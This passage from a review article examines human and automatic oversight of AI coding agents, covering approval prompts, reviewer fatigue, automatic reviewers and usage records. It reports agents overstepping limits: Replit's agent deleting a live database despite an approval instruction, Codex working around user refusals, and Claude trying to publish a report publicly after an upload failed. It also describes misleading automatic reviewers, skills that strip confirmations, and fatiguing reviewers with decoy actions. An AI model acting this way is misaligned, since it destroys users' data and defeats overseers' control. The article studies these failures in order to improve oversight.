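An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could be due to chance. Overall, people did about as well before seeing a visible failure as afterwards (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, planting an obvious error might make a developer more attentive to the next request but not to later ones.

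The effects of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the rise. Some had probably guessed what the study was about by then, including one who suspected "a trap in the questions".

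More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent faults. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Beginners can use a coding agent to produce programs they could not have written, and may be unable to check the code no matter how attentive they are. A demanding prompt does little to help a user who can't recognize a correct answer.

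### The cost of checking

A person who wants to check an agent's work usually starts from the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions across 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Another language model, given only the report, could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

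The reports mentioned about the same share of actions in sessions that later needed a person's correction as in those that did not. Leaving things out is not in itself a fault, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless, but users cannot tell from a thin report that something has gone wrong. To find out, they have to read the log, which may take more time than the decision seems worth.

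In the approval study, people took about 17 seconds longer per request with the assembled prompt than with the short description. For a developer who gets sixty requests a day, that adds 17 minutes a day. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the extra reading adds up to nearly five hours for each dangerous request. The assembled prompt raises the chance of refusing a dangerous request from 45% to 76%, so as a rough estimate, refusing one more dangerous request takes about 15 hours of extra reading.

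Fifteen hours might be worth spending to save the only copy of a live database, but not to prevent a mistake that takes ten minutes to undo. The developer would also wrongly refuse about three or four more harmless requests every day. The estimate probably overstates the prompt's benefit, because it assumes that people would read as carefully when one request in a thousand is harmful as they did when half were. The experiments on searching for rare targets make that very unlikely.

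Suppose an automatic reviewer handled most of the requests, so that one in ten of those that reached the developer was dangerous. By the same calculation, the developer would then spend about nine extra minutes reading for each additional dangerous request refused. Filtering makes careful reading practical, whether or not it leaves people less tired. The calculation doesn't count dangerous requests that the automatic reviewer allows, which the developer would never see.

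### The comparison still missing

The studies fairly consistently found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. A tidier display raised confidence without exposing more errors, and programmers stayed confident when they missed silent faults. The studies also suggest that people do better with evidence about the particular action than with a general reminder to be careful, though only the approval study tested this directly. In every study that measured how many problems people let through, the share was substantial even under the best conditions.

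They are much less informative about rare dangers, because most of them made problems common.

| Study | Cases with a problem | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | People and an automatic reviewer |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Half | Four prompts |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Half | Two displays of finished work |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Four tasks in six | Correct code, silent faults and visible failures |
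| Li and colleagues | All | Three kinds of warning |
| Tang and colleagues | All | Working alone and supervising |

Designers of coding agents most need to know whether a better prompt still works after a long run of harmless requests, but none of these studies tested this. Half of the requests in the approval study, which used better prompts, were harmful, and Anthropic, which made the danger rare, used only ordinary prompts.

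These experiments also didn't test whether people supervise better when software handles the routine requests, as Trębacz and colleagues expect, or gradually lose the skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. An experiment could randomly assign developers to four groups. Two groups would answer every request, and two would answer only the few that an automatic reviewer passed on. In each pair, one group would get ordinary prompts and the other would get prompts that include the evidence. Each developer would eventually get a dangerous request that would do nothing if approved.

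If ordinary prompts lead 13.6% of people to refuse, as in Anthropic's test, such an experiment would need about 135 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a design that doubles that rate. Four groups would need roughly half as many testers as Anthropic hired. Running the study for several weeks on the developers' own projects would be harder, but a single session would be too short to show whether being asked less often had left people less tired or out of practice.

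## Usage records and interviews from deployed agents

Users of deployed agents answer approval prompts on their own projects, often for months. The largest published records of their answers come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people had stopped reading. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approved about 99% of requests in real work at OpenAI but refused 90% of the overeager actions in a set of invented test cases.

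People also refuse more requests than danger alone would explain. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, users who refuse 3% of requests refuse about thirty for every dangerous one they see. Most of these refusals are presumably because the agent has misunderstood the job or chosen a clumsy method. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous request.

Users reject plans more often than commands, which shows that they don't approve everything. Anthropic infers that they look at plans more closely, which is plausible. But a plan covers a whole task, so it contains more to object to than a single command does. Somebody who refused 3% of commands at random would refuse at least one in about 39% of tasks that needed sixteen commands. People could therefore be equally strict about plans and commands and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. Rejecting a plan is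 also an easy way to get a better draft, since the agent hasn't started work. Anthropic doesn't report how often people rejected plans because they were dangerous.

### Users who stopped the prompts

The approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see because they have set rules to skip them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so between about 24% and 48% of users had switched off most of the prompts' protection against dangerous commands.

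A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found another workaround at OpenAI, where one settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

So the 97% approval rate covers only users who still accept being prompted, and only commands they haven't already allowed. The workarounds are stronger evidence against frequent prompts than the approval rate is, because users can't catch anything at a prompt they never see. Some of the users who skipped the checks may have been working in a sandbox or on a throwaway copy, where doing so is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

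### What changes with experience

People who use Claude Code more also let it do more without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

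Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less comforting interpretation is that many people stop checking and interrupt somewhat more often because they discover problems late. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users don't intervene in more than 90% of turns. That figure has the same weakness as the approval rate, because most turns may not need an interruption, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

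Experienced users' shift from manual to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. If sessions are about equally long and the interruption rate under each method stays fixed, the shift alone would produce that rise only if people interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. Such a wide gap is possible but unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

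The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause.

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical information or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
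| To change the requirements | 5% |

Preventing damage isn't on this list of common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented some. People who interrupt are following the work at that moment, but mostly to get the result they want. A developer can notice that the agent is building the wrong page and still miss a command that deletes the database.

The agent also stops on its own more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of those stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which resembles what Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%.

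Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so nobody was involved in at least a third of the actions on the most complex tasks. Approving every step is less practical on tasks with more steps, but people are also least likely to understand the results of those tasks without having followed the work.

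### What developers say they do

Interviews give some reason to doubt that experienced users actively watch their agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 experienced developers worked in July and August 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but they rarely monitored it as it ran. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. They had also divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch.

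The developers reviewed the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. But some used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests in this way would have missed every silent fault in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the group may not represent developers in general.

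*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed a broader group in 2026. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the paper treats as a probable underestimate because the answers were self-reported.

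More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible, but it works only if people can recognize them, and a request to run an ordinary-looking script may not stand out. People can also skip checks they meant to make when they are short of time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

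Some people who rely on an automatic reviewer still make the most serious decisions themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems through Terraform. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these success stories to promote its product, so they don't show how common such care is. Zhou also described leaving an agent to work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when nobody would interrupt it, even if they follow it closely during the day.

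### How the automatic reviewer works

Anthropic lets Claude Code read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without automatic review. The edits are exempt because the user can inspect and undo them. Nearly everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, including shell commands and requests to websites. Narrow permission rules that the user has written still apply, but Claude Code ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, while the reviewer is on. In manual mode, many users had written broad rules that let the agent act without anyone checking.

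The quick first stage leans towards blocking, and the slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flags. At both stages, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Its decision therefore cannot be influenced by a persuasive but wrong explanation or a hostile instruction hidden in a web page. The disadvantage is that it lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

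When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if the agent is working unattended.

Anthropic found that in most misses, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A short question would probably be worth the interruption in such cases, because the user knows what they meant. But the reviewer can't easily identify these cases, because it has already inferred that the user agreed.

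These designs greatly reduce how often agents interrupt their users. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making the reviewer the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety results it published to support the change come only from Claude Code. Developers can test code and undo many changes, but someone using an agent for email cannot take back a sent message.

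### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm with and without the reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer.

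Those are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flagged harmless ones. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and six in each mode did serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 89 harmless ones with manual approval and 244 harmless ones with the reviewer, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions it graded.

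Users also chose which mode to work in. If many of them switch to manual approval for live systems, as Kunsman does, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But sessions with the reviewer may run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that a standing rule allowed without prompting the user. The comparison is consistent with the claim that the reviewer prevents harm, but it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, in which people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

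### Other companies' agents

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a similar role. It handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as requests to leave the sandbox, edit files outside the permitted folders or open a new website. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. They also found that it could be misled into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

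People who still approve Codex's actions themselves can allow an action once or allow that type of action for the session. Copilot CLI, a command-line agent from Microsoft's GitHub, offers a similar choice. A technical limit also prevents GitHub's coding agent from putting changes directly into the main version of the code, though it can save work to a separate branch, which is a parallel copy.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published by Google in December 2025, describes a similar combination for the browser's agent. A second model checks the agent's proposed actions without reading the web page. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites (such as banks), signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase.

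Unlike these designs, OpenAI's Watch Mode was meant to require the user to watch. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the agent would pause on sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that he tried this on GitHub and an online banking site, and that on both the agent kept working after he switched to another application. One person's trial in launch week cannot show how often Watch Mode failed, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

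Watch Mode, which OpenAI included in Operator and then in ChatGPT agent, is the closest thing to a driver attention check that a major AI company has put into an agent, but there is almost no evidence about whether it worked. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it published test results on how reliably the agent asked for confirmation, but none on whether Watch Mode kept users attentive. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs people to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser.

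### Prompts that were missing or ignored

An agent may also fail to ask because its instructions tell it not to. Many agents load "skills", reusable instruction files that people share and copy. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analysed 1.53 million skills in English and estimated that about one in 17 contained an instruction that loosened human oversight, such as telling the agent to publish code without confirmation or to skip a safety check. About 70% of these instructions applied in all circumstances. Skills that installed software or ran shell code had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one as other skills with as much content about oversight.

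Most of the instructions that loosened oversight simply let a job run without stopping, and instructions that tightened it were more than twice as common. The estimate is also rough, because Sanko and Tian used software to find the loosening instructions. In a test on 400 passages, the software caught 61% of them, and 30% of the passages it picked out were false positives.

A skill cannot remove a prompt that the surrounding software enforces, although it can tell the agent to use an option that suppresses one. It can more easily remove a prompt that the model chooses whether to show. Sanko and Tian studied the text of skills, not what agents did with them, so it is unclear how many prompts disappeared. Users may not realize that a skill they copied has affected when their agent prompts them. Two open-source programs for finding dangerous skills caught at most 46% of the loosening instructions.

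An instruction to wait for approval can offer little protection when the software doesn't enforce it. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database despite such an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects live data even if the agent never asks for approval and the user isn't paying attention.

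Agents can also work around a refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. This is not necessarily a malfunction, because developers design agents to try another approach when one is blocked.

When an agent's first attempt fails, its workaround can be worse than the original action. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A user who refuses a command may object only to that command or to anything with the same effect, and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users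 rule out a whole approach, so they don't have to recognize and refuse each new version of it.

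## Models of how often an agent should ask

A request for approval takes the user's time and may leave less attention for the next one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) treats attention as a scarce resource and every needless prompt as harming whatever needs that person's attention later. Economists call such harm an externality, with pollution as the usual example. The paper discusses a tax on prompts as a possible remedy.

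The idea of calculating when software should ask dates back to at least 1999. Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, describes a scheme from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) in which software uses two confidence thresholds to decide whether to act, ask or wait. Recent models also account for conditions that arise with agents, such as a reviewer who gets tired, a task with many steps, or several agents that need the same person.

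### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard program that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. The person's reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action. After l reviews, it is

max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where C is the number of requests the person reviews before fatigue begins, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can go. Turan sets r_min at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request then lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th. A developer who answered sixty requests would finish the day at 30%.

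In the simulation, the best policy sends the reviewer an intermediate number of actions. A guard that sends too few lets dangerous actions through itself, while one that sends too many tires the reviewer, who then lets them through.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
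|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in anyone. The conclusion that too many requests make people less safe follows from the assumption, so the simulation can't confirm it. If the reviewer could get through all the requests without tiring, sending them all would be best.

A designer shouldn't copy the 64% either, because Turan used 125 coding actions chosen to be difficult and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, the best share to send would presumably be far lower.

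The labels are also open to dispute. Turan assigned them alone, then had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three reviewers' agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A model playing three roles is a weak substitute for three people, but people would probably disagree too, since installing an unfamiliar package, for example, may be routine in one company and forbidden in another.

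Anthropic's professional testers offer a rough comparison. Their refusal rate fell during a session, as Turan's model would predict, but it started at about 17%, already below the 20% at which the exhausted reviewer in the model ends up.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated experts get better as they warm up, then worse as they tire, and recover overnight. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% and falls towards 50%. The researchers trained a program to decide which images the expert should classify and which to leave to an AI, within a limit on the expert's workload. The program did better than methods that assume a person's accuracy never changes, which is expected because the simulated experts' accuracy did change.

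Neither model includes the gradual loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear. Both treat attention as something people use up within a session, so neither can show whether a developer who answers three requests a month would still know what to look for.

An attacker could also deliberately tire a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with C set to 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the person, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after fifty harmless ones. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about a hundred harmless actions. By 250 harmless actions, the more selective guard offered no extra protection.

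### When to check a long task

Most of an agent's mistakes waste time but are not dangerous. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated how often an agent should pause so that its user can check its work. They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

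The model adds up the time spent checking and correcting the agent's work. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step 4, and the agent pauses again after step 8. The user checks the result, and if it is right, the agent continues. If step 6 was the first mistake, the user also has to inspect steps 5 and 6, and the agent has to redo steps 6, 7 and 8. The model weights the time for each possible outcome by its probability, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the pauses that minimize the total expected time.

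When mistakes are rare and the task is long, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2c ÷ (e × (d + r)))

where c is the time a check takes, e is the chance of a mistake at each step, and d and r are the times needed to inspect and redo one step. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent edits images and gets 9% of steps wrong. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing one takes 10. The formula gives an interval of about four steps. Checks and repairs then add about 6 seconds per step, compared with 12 if the user checks every step and 14 if they check every sixteen.

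Because of the square root, a user can check half as often only if the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes. An agent has reason to pause less often when checks are slow and more often when repairs are slow.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's pauses on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each type of task with the pauses and, for comparison, with only a single check at the end. The pauses cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of people preferred them. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

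The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates the researchers used to schedule the pauses, about a third of tasks would have had no mistakes, and pauses only slow such tasks down. People also spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent. Somebody who answers email while waiting might prefer one long check to several short interruptions.

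Time is the only loss in this model, which assumes that the agent can always redo a bad step. An agent can refill a shopping cart but may be unable to restore a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest future work on mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes that people who check will find the mistake, but the first eight people failed to identify it in five of their forty trials.

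### Several questions for one person

A person who runs several agents may have questions from more than one waiting at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its job.

Answering one agent delays the others, and the model counts that delay as a loss. Suppose a manager is free half the time and can answer one question per hour when free. Two agents, one with an urgent task, cannot continue without an answer. Each hour of delay adds a loss of 4 for the urgent task and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait an extra two hours on average, for a loss of 2.

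In this model, asking as rarely as possible is a poor goal. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. For example, an agent buying supplies could ask the manager how long a delivery can take, then compare prices while it waits. If it finds the answer in an old order first, it can withdraw the question. Across 864 simulated cases, costs were on average 18% to 31% lower under a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other than under three standard rules for when to ask.

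In the model, the person always answers correctly and never tires, so the model is more useful for questions about preferences than for requests to approve dangerous commands.

A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight language models doing customer-service tasks for simulated users. They measured the demand on the user's attention by counting questions and adding a penalty for those that were hard to read or not worth asking. Limits of one to three questions reduced this demand by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their score on the tasks.

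That understates the loss from the limits, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the demand on users' attention by just 16%.

The number of questions also doesn't fully measure the burden. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. Most of that difference came from questions that weren't worth asking, rather than from long ones.

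Once an agent reached its limit, it had to continue without further answers. This may be acceptable when the missing detail is minor, such as a colour preference, but not when the agent doesn't know which database to delete. The limit did not apply to confirmations that the task's rules required, and a limit on an agent's safety prompts would need a similar exemption.

### A thousand actions, two of them dangerous

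Figures from earlier experiments allow a rough comparison between asking people and using an automatic reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. Suppose also that people take 16.3 seconds to answer a plain prompt, as in the approval study with 80 volunteers, and refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. If the agent asked about every action, people would spend about 4.5 hours answering and catch an average of 0.27 of the two dangerous actions.

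Now suppose an automatic reviewer flags 20 actions, including 89% of the dangerous ones. A person could review the 20 with the best prompt from the approval study, which took 33.2 seconds and led people to refuse 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones. Or the automatic reviewer could block all 20 without asking anybody.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 2 | Harmless actions stopped | Person's time |
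|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt for every action | 0.27 | Unknown | 4.5 hours |
| Automatic reviewer, then a person | 1.35 | About 3 | 11 minutes |
| Automatic reviewer alone | 1.78 | About 18 | None |

These inputs come from different studies and aren't fully comparable. The volunteers who took 16.3 seconds refused 45% of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. At 45%, plain prompts would catch 0.9 dangerous actions, still only half as many as the automatic reviewer alone. The 75.8% comes from a study in which half the requests were harmful. In this model only about one in eleven would be, so people might catch a smaller share.

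Adding a person lowers the number of dangerous actions stopped, because the person sees only what the automatic reviewer has flagged and wrongly approves some of it. A person with perfect attention would only match the 1.78 dangerous actions the automatic reviewer stops alone. If people approved flagged actions as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the person and reviewer together would stop about 0.26, no more than asking a person about every action.

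In this arrangement, the person releases about 16 harmless actions that an automatic block would have stopped, but also lets through 0.43 dangerous ones and spends 11 minutes reading. If a wrongful block wastes a minute, because the agent quickly finds another way, asking the person is worthwhile only when a dangerous action does less than about ten minutes' damage. If it wastes ten minutes, the limit rises to about five and a half hours. Either way, an automatic block is better than a prompt for a command that could destroy a live database.

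The result also depends on what else could check the flagged actions. Applying the error rates of Anthropic's early two-stage reviewer to the same 1,000 actions shows how its slower second stage compares with a person.

| Who checks what the first stage flags | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 2 | Harmless actions stopped | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so every flagged action is blocked | 1.87 | About 85 | None |
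| A person with the best prompt | 1.42 | About 12 | 48 minutes |
| The slower second stage | 1.66 | About 4 | None |

The second stage does better than the person on every measure in the table. To match it, people would have to refuse about 89% of the dangerous actions they saw and only 5% of the harmless ones. An expert with good evidence may be able to do that, but none of the experiments on prompts for agents came close. Anthropic's miss rates are rough, so the gap could be smaller or larger.

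A person can catch additional dangers only by looking at actions that the software would otherwise allow. Reviewing all 980 such actions in the earlier example would take nine hours and catch at most about 0.17 dangerous ones, or one for every 54 hours of reading.

Asking only about cases the software can't decide is much more efficient. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* can report that it lacks enough evidence, and in tests it did so for six of 120 violations and two of 120 harmless cases. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 actions would be unclear. Reviewing them would take nine minutes and, if the software would otherwise have allowed them, stop an average of 0.08 dangerous actions, or about one for every two hours of reading. This is only a rough estimate because the counts of six and two are so small, but two hours is little time to spend on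 preventing the loss of a live database.

### When an interruption is worth it

An agent should ask its user before an action, instead of simply going ahead, when

chance of harm × chance that asking prevents it × damage > time to check + cost of wrongly refusing + attention taken from later requests

The damage depends on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to reverse. Anthropic combined the two when it graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible change in the user's workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm across a company).

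Suppose the developer's Terraform command has a 1% chance of deleting the live database, and the developer would catch the mistake three times out of four if asked to approve the command. If rebuilding the database would take 200 hours, asking saves an average of an hour and a half and takes about half a minute of reading. If a backup could restore it in 20 minutes, asking saves an average of only nine seconds, less than the reading takes. Making a backup first can therefore be better than asking for permission.

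An action's severity alone is not a reason to ask the user about it. If nobody could have a good reason to approve the action, the software should block it, as with the few prescriptions that justify a hard stop.

A question is most useful when the user knows something that the agent can't find out. *Ask Less, Ask Better* scores a question highly only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, it isn't already in the conversation, and the agent can't look it up. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate copies of the code, and it tried to delete copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only those on their own computer. Asking which ones they meant would meet these conditions. Asking the user whether a complicated command is safe often wouldn't, because software may be better at working that out.

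The longer a command takes to check, the more time asking takes and the less likely it is to prevent harm. If a user needs ten minutes to understand a command, many people will approve it without understanding it, and some will turn off the prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without approval.

Of the drawbacks of asking, the loss of attention to later requests is the hardest to estimate. In Turan's model with C at 25, if the developer has answered 29 requests and will get 20 more, an extra request now makes the developer two percentage points less reliable on each of those 20. If all possible harms are equally bad, the extra request prevents more harm than it causes only if it is at least 44% as likely to be dangerous as a typical later one.

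Anthropic's figures give a similar threshold, about 49%, if refusals fell in a straight line from 17% to 5% over fifty requests. The results are close because the threshold depends on how fast reliability falls relative to its current level, not on the level itself. Nobody has measured the true curve, and other causes may explain part of the decline Anthropic saw. But if either curve is roughly right, adding a request that is a tenth as likely to be dangerous as the others would make the developer less safe.

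## Arguments over who should carry the burden of attention

Even if researchers knew exactly how many dangerous commands people catch with each kind of prompt, designers would still disagree about when to ask for approval, because a request also takes up someone's time, records who authorized the action and may determine who gets blamed.

### The case for deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their case has four premises:

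1. Agents are too flexible for developers to test every possible sequence of actions before release, so somebody has to supervise them as they work.
2. A good supervisor needs critical judgement, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
3. People lose these abilities when they rely on automation for a long time.
4. Today's agents ask people for approval but do little to keep them able to judge.

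They conclude that developers and employers should treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

The third premise needs more direct support. The evidence offered about AI includes accounts by individual users, one of them an anonymous Reddit post, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Neither shows whether a developer who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer bad commands than before. Research on older kinds of automation makes the worry reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown.

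Some critics expect people to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts on a person's authority. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. That last point may also count against any training course or prompt design, since it would quickly go out of date too.

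Supporters of friction partly accept that better explanations and logs would help. But explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting, and no display relieves fatigue. Supporters also doubt that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when such answers make them less sceptical.

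A critic could also accept everything Mitchell and colleagues say about fading skill but conclude the opposite, that perhaps designers should give people less supervision to do if it wears them down. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably answer that somebody still has to deal with the failures that software can't handle.

The evidence for their proposed remedies is uneven.

| Proposal | Nearest evidence |
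|---|---|
| Record your own view before you see the AI's | One of three designs that together reduced acceptance of wrong advice about meals |
| Plant errors to see who catches them | Mixed results in visual searches and real workplaces |
| Take regular breaks | Helped people watching a clock, but made no clear difference to airport screeners' detection |
| Answer questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | A chatbot that replied with questions helped people remember their text, which is not the same as approving an action |
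| Rotate people between tasks | Recommended from research on other automation |
| Track whether people seek more evidence as the stakes rise | A new proposal, which the paper does not test |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as its user tires | A new proposal, which the paper does not test |

Several of these remedies only work within an organization. A company can rotate its staff, or assign approvals to somebody who gains nothing from approving quickly, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A developer working alone has nobody to hand approvals to, and has a reason to approve quickly because they badly want the migration finished.

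### The case for automatic oversight

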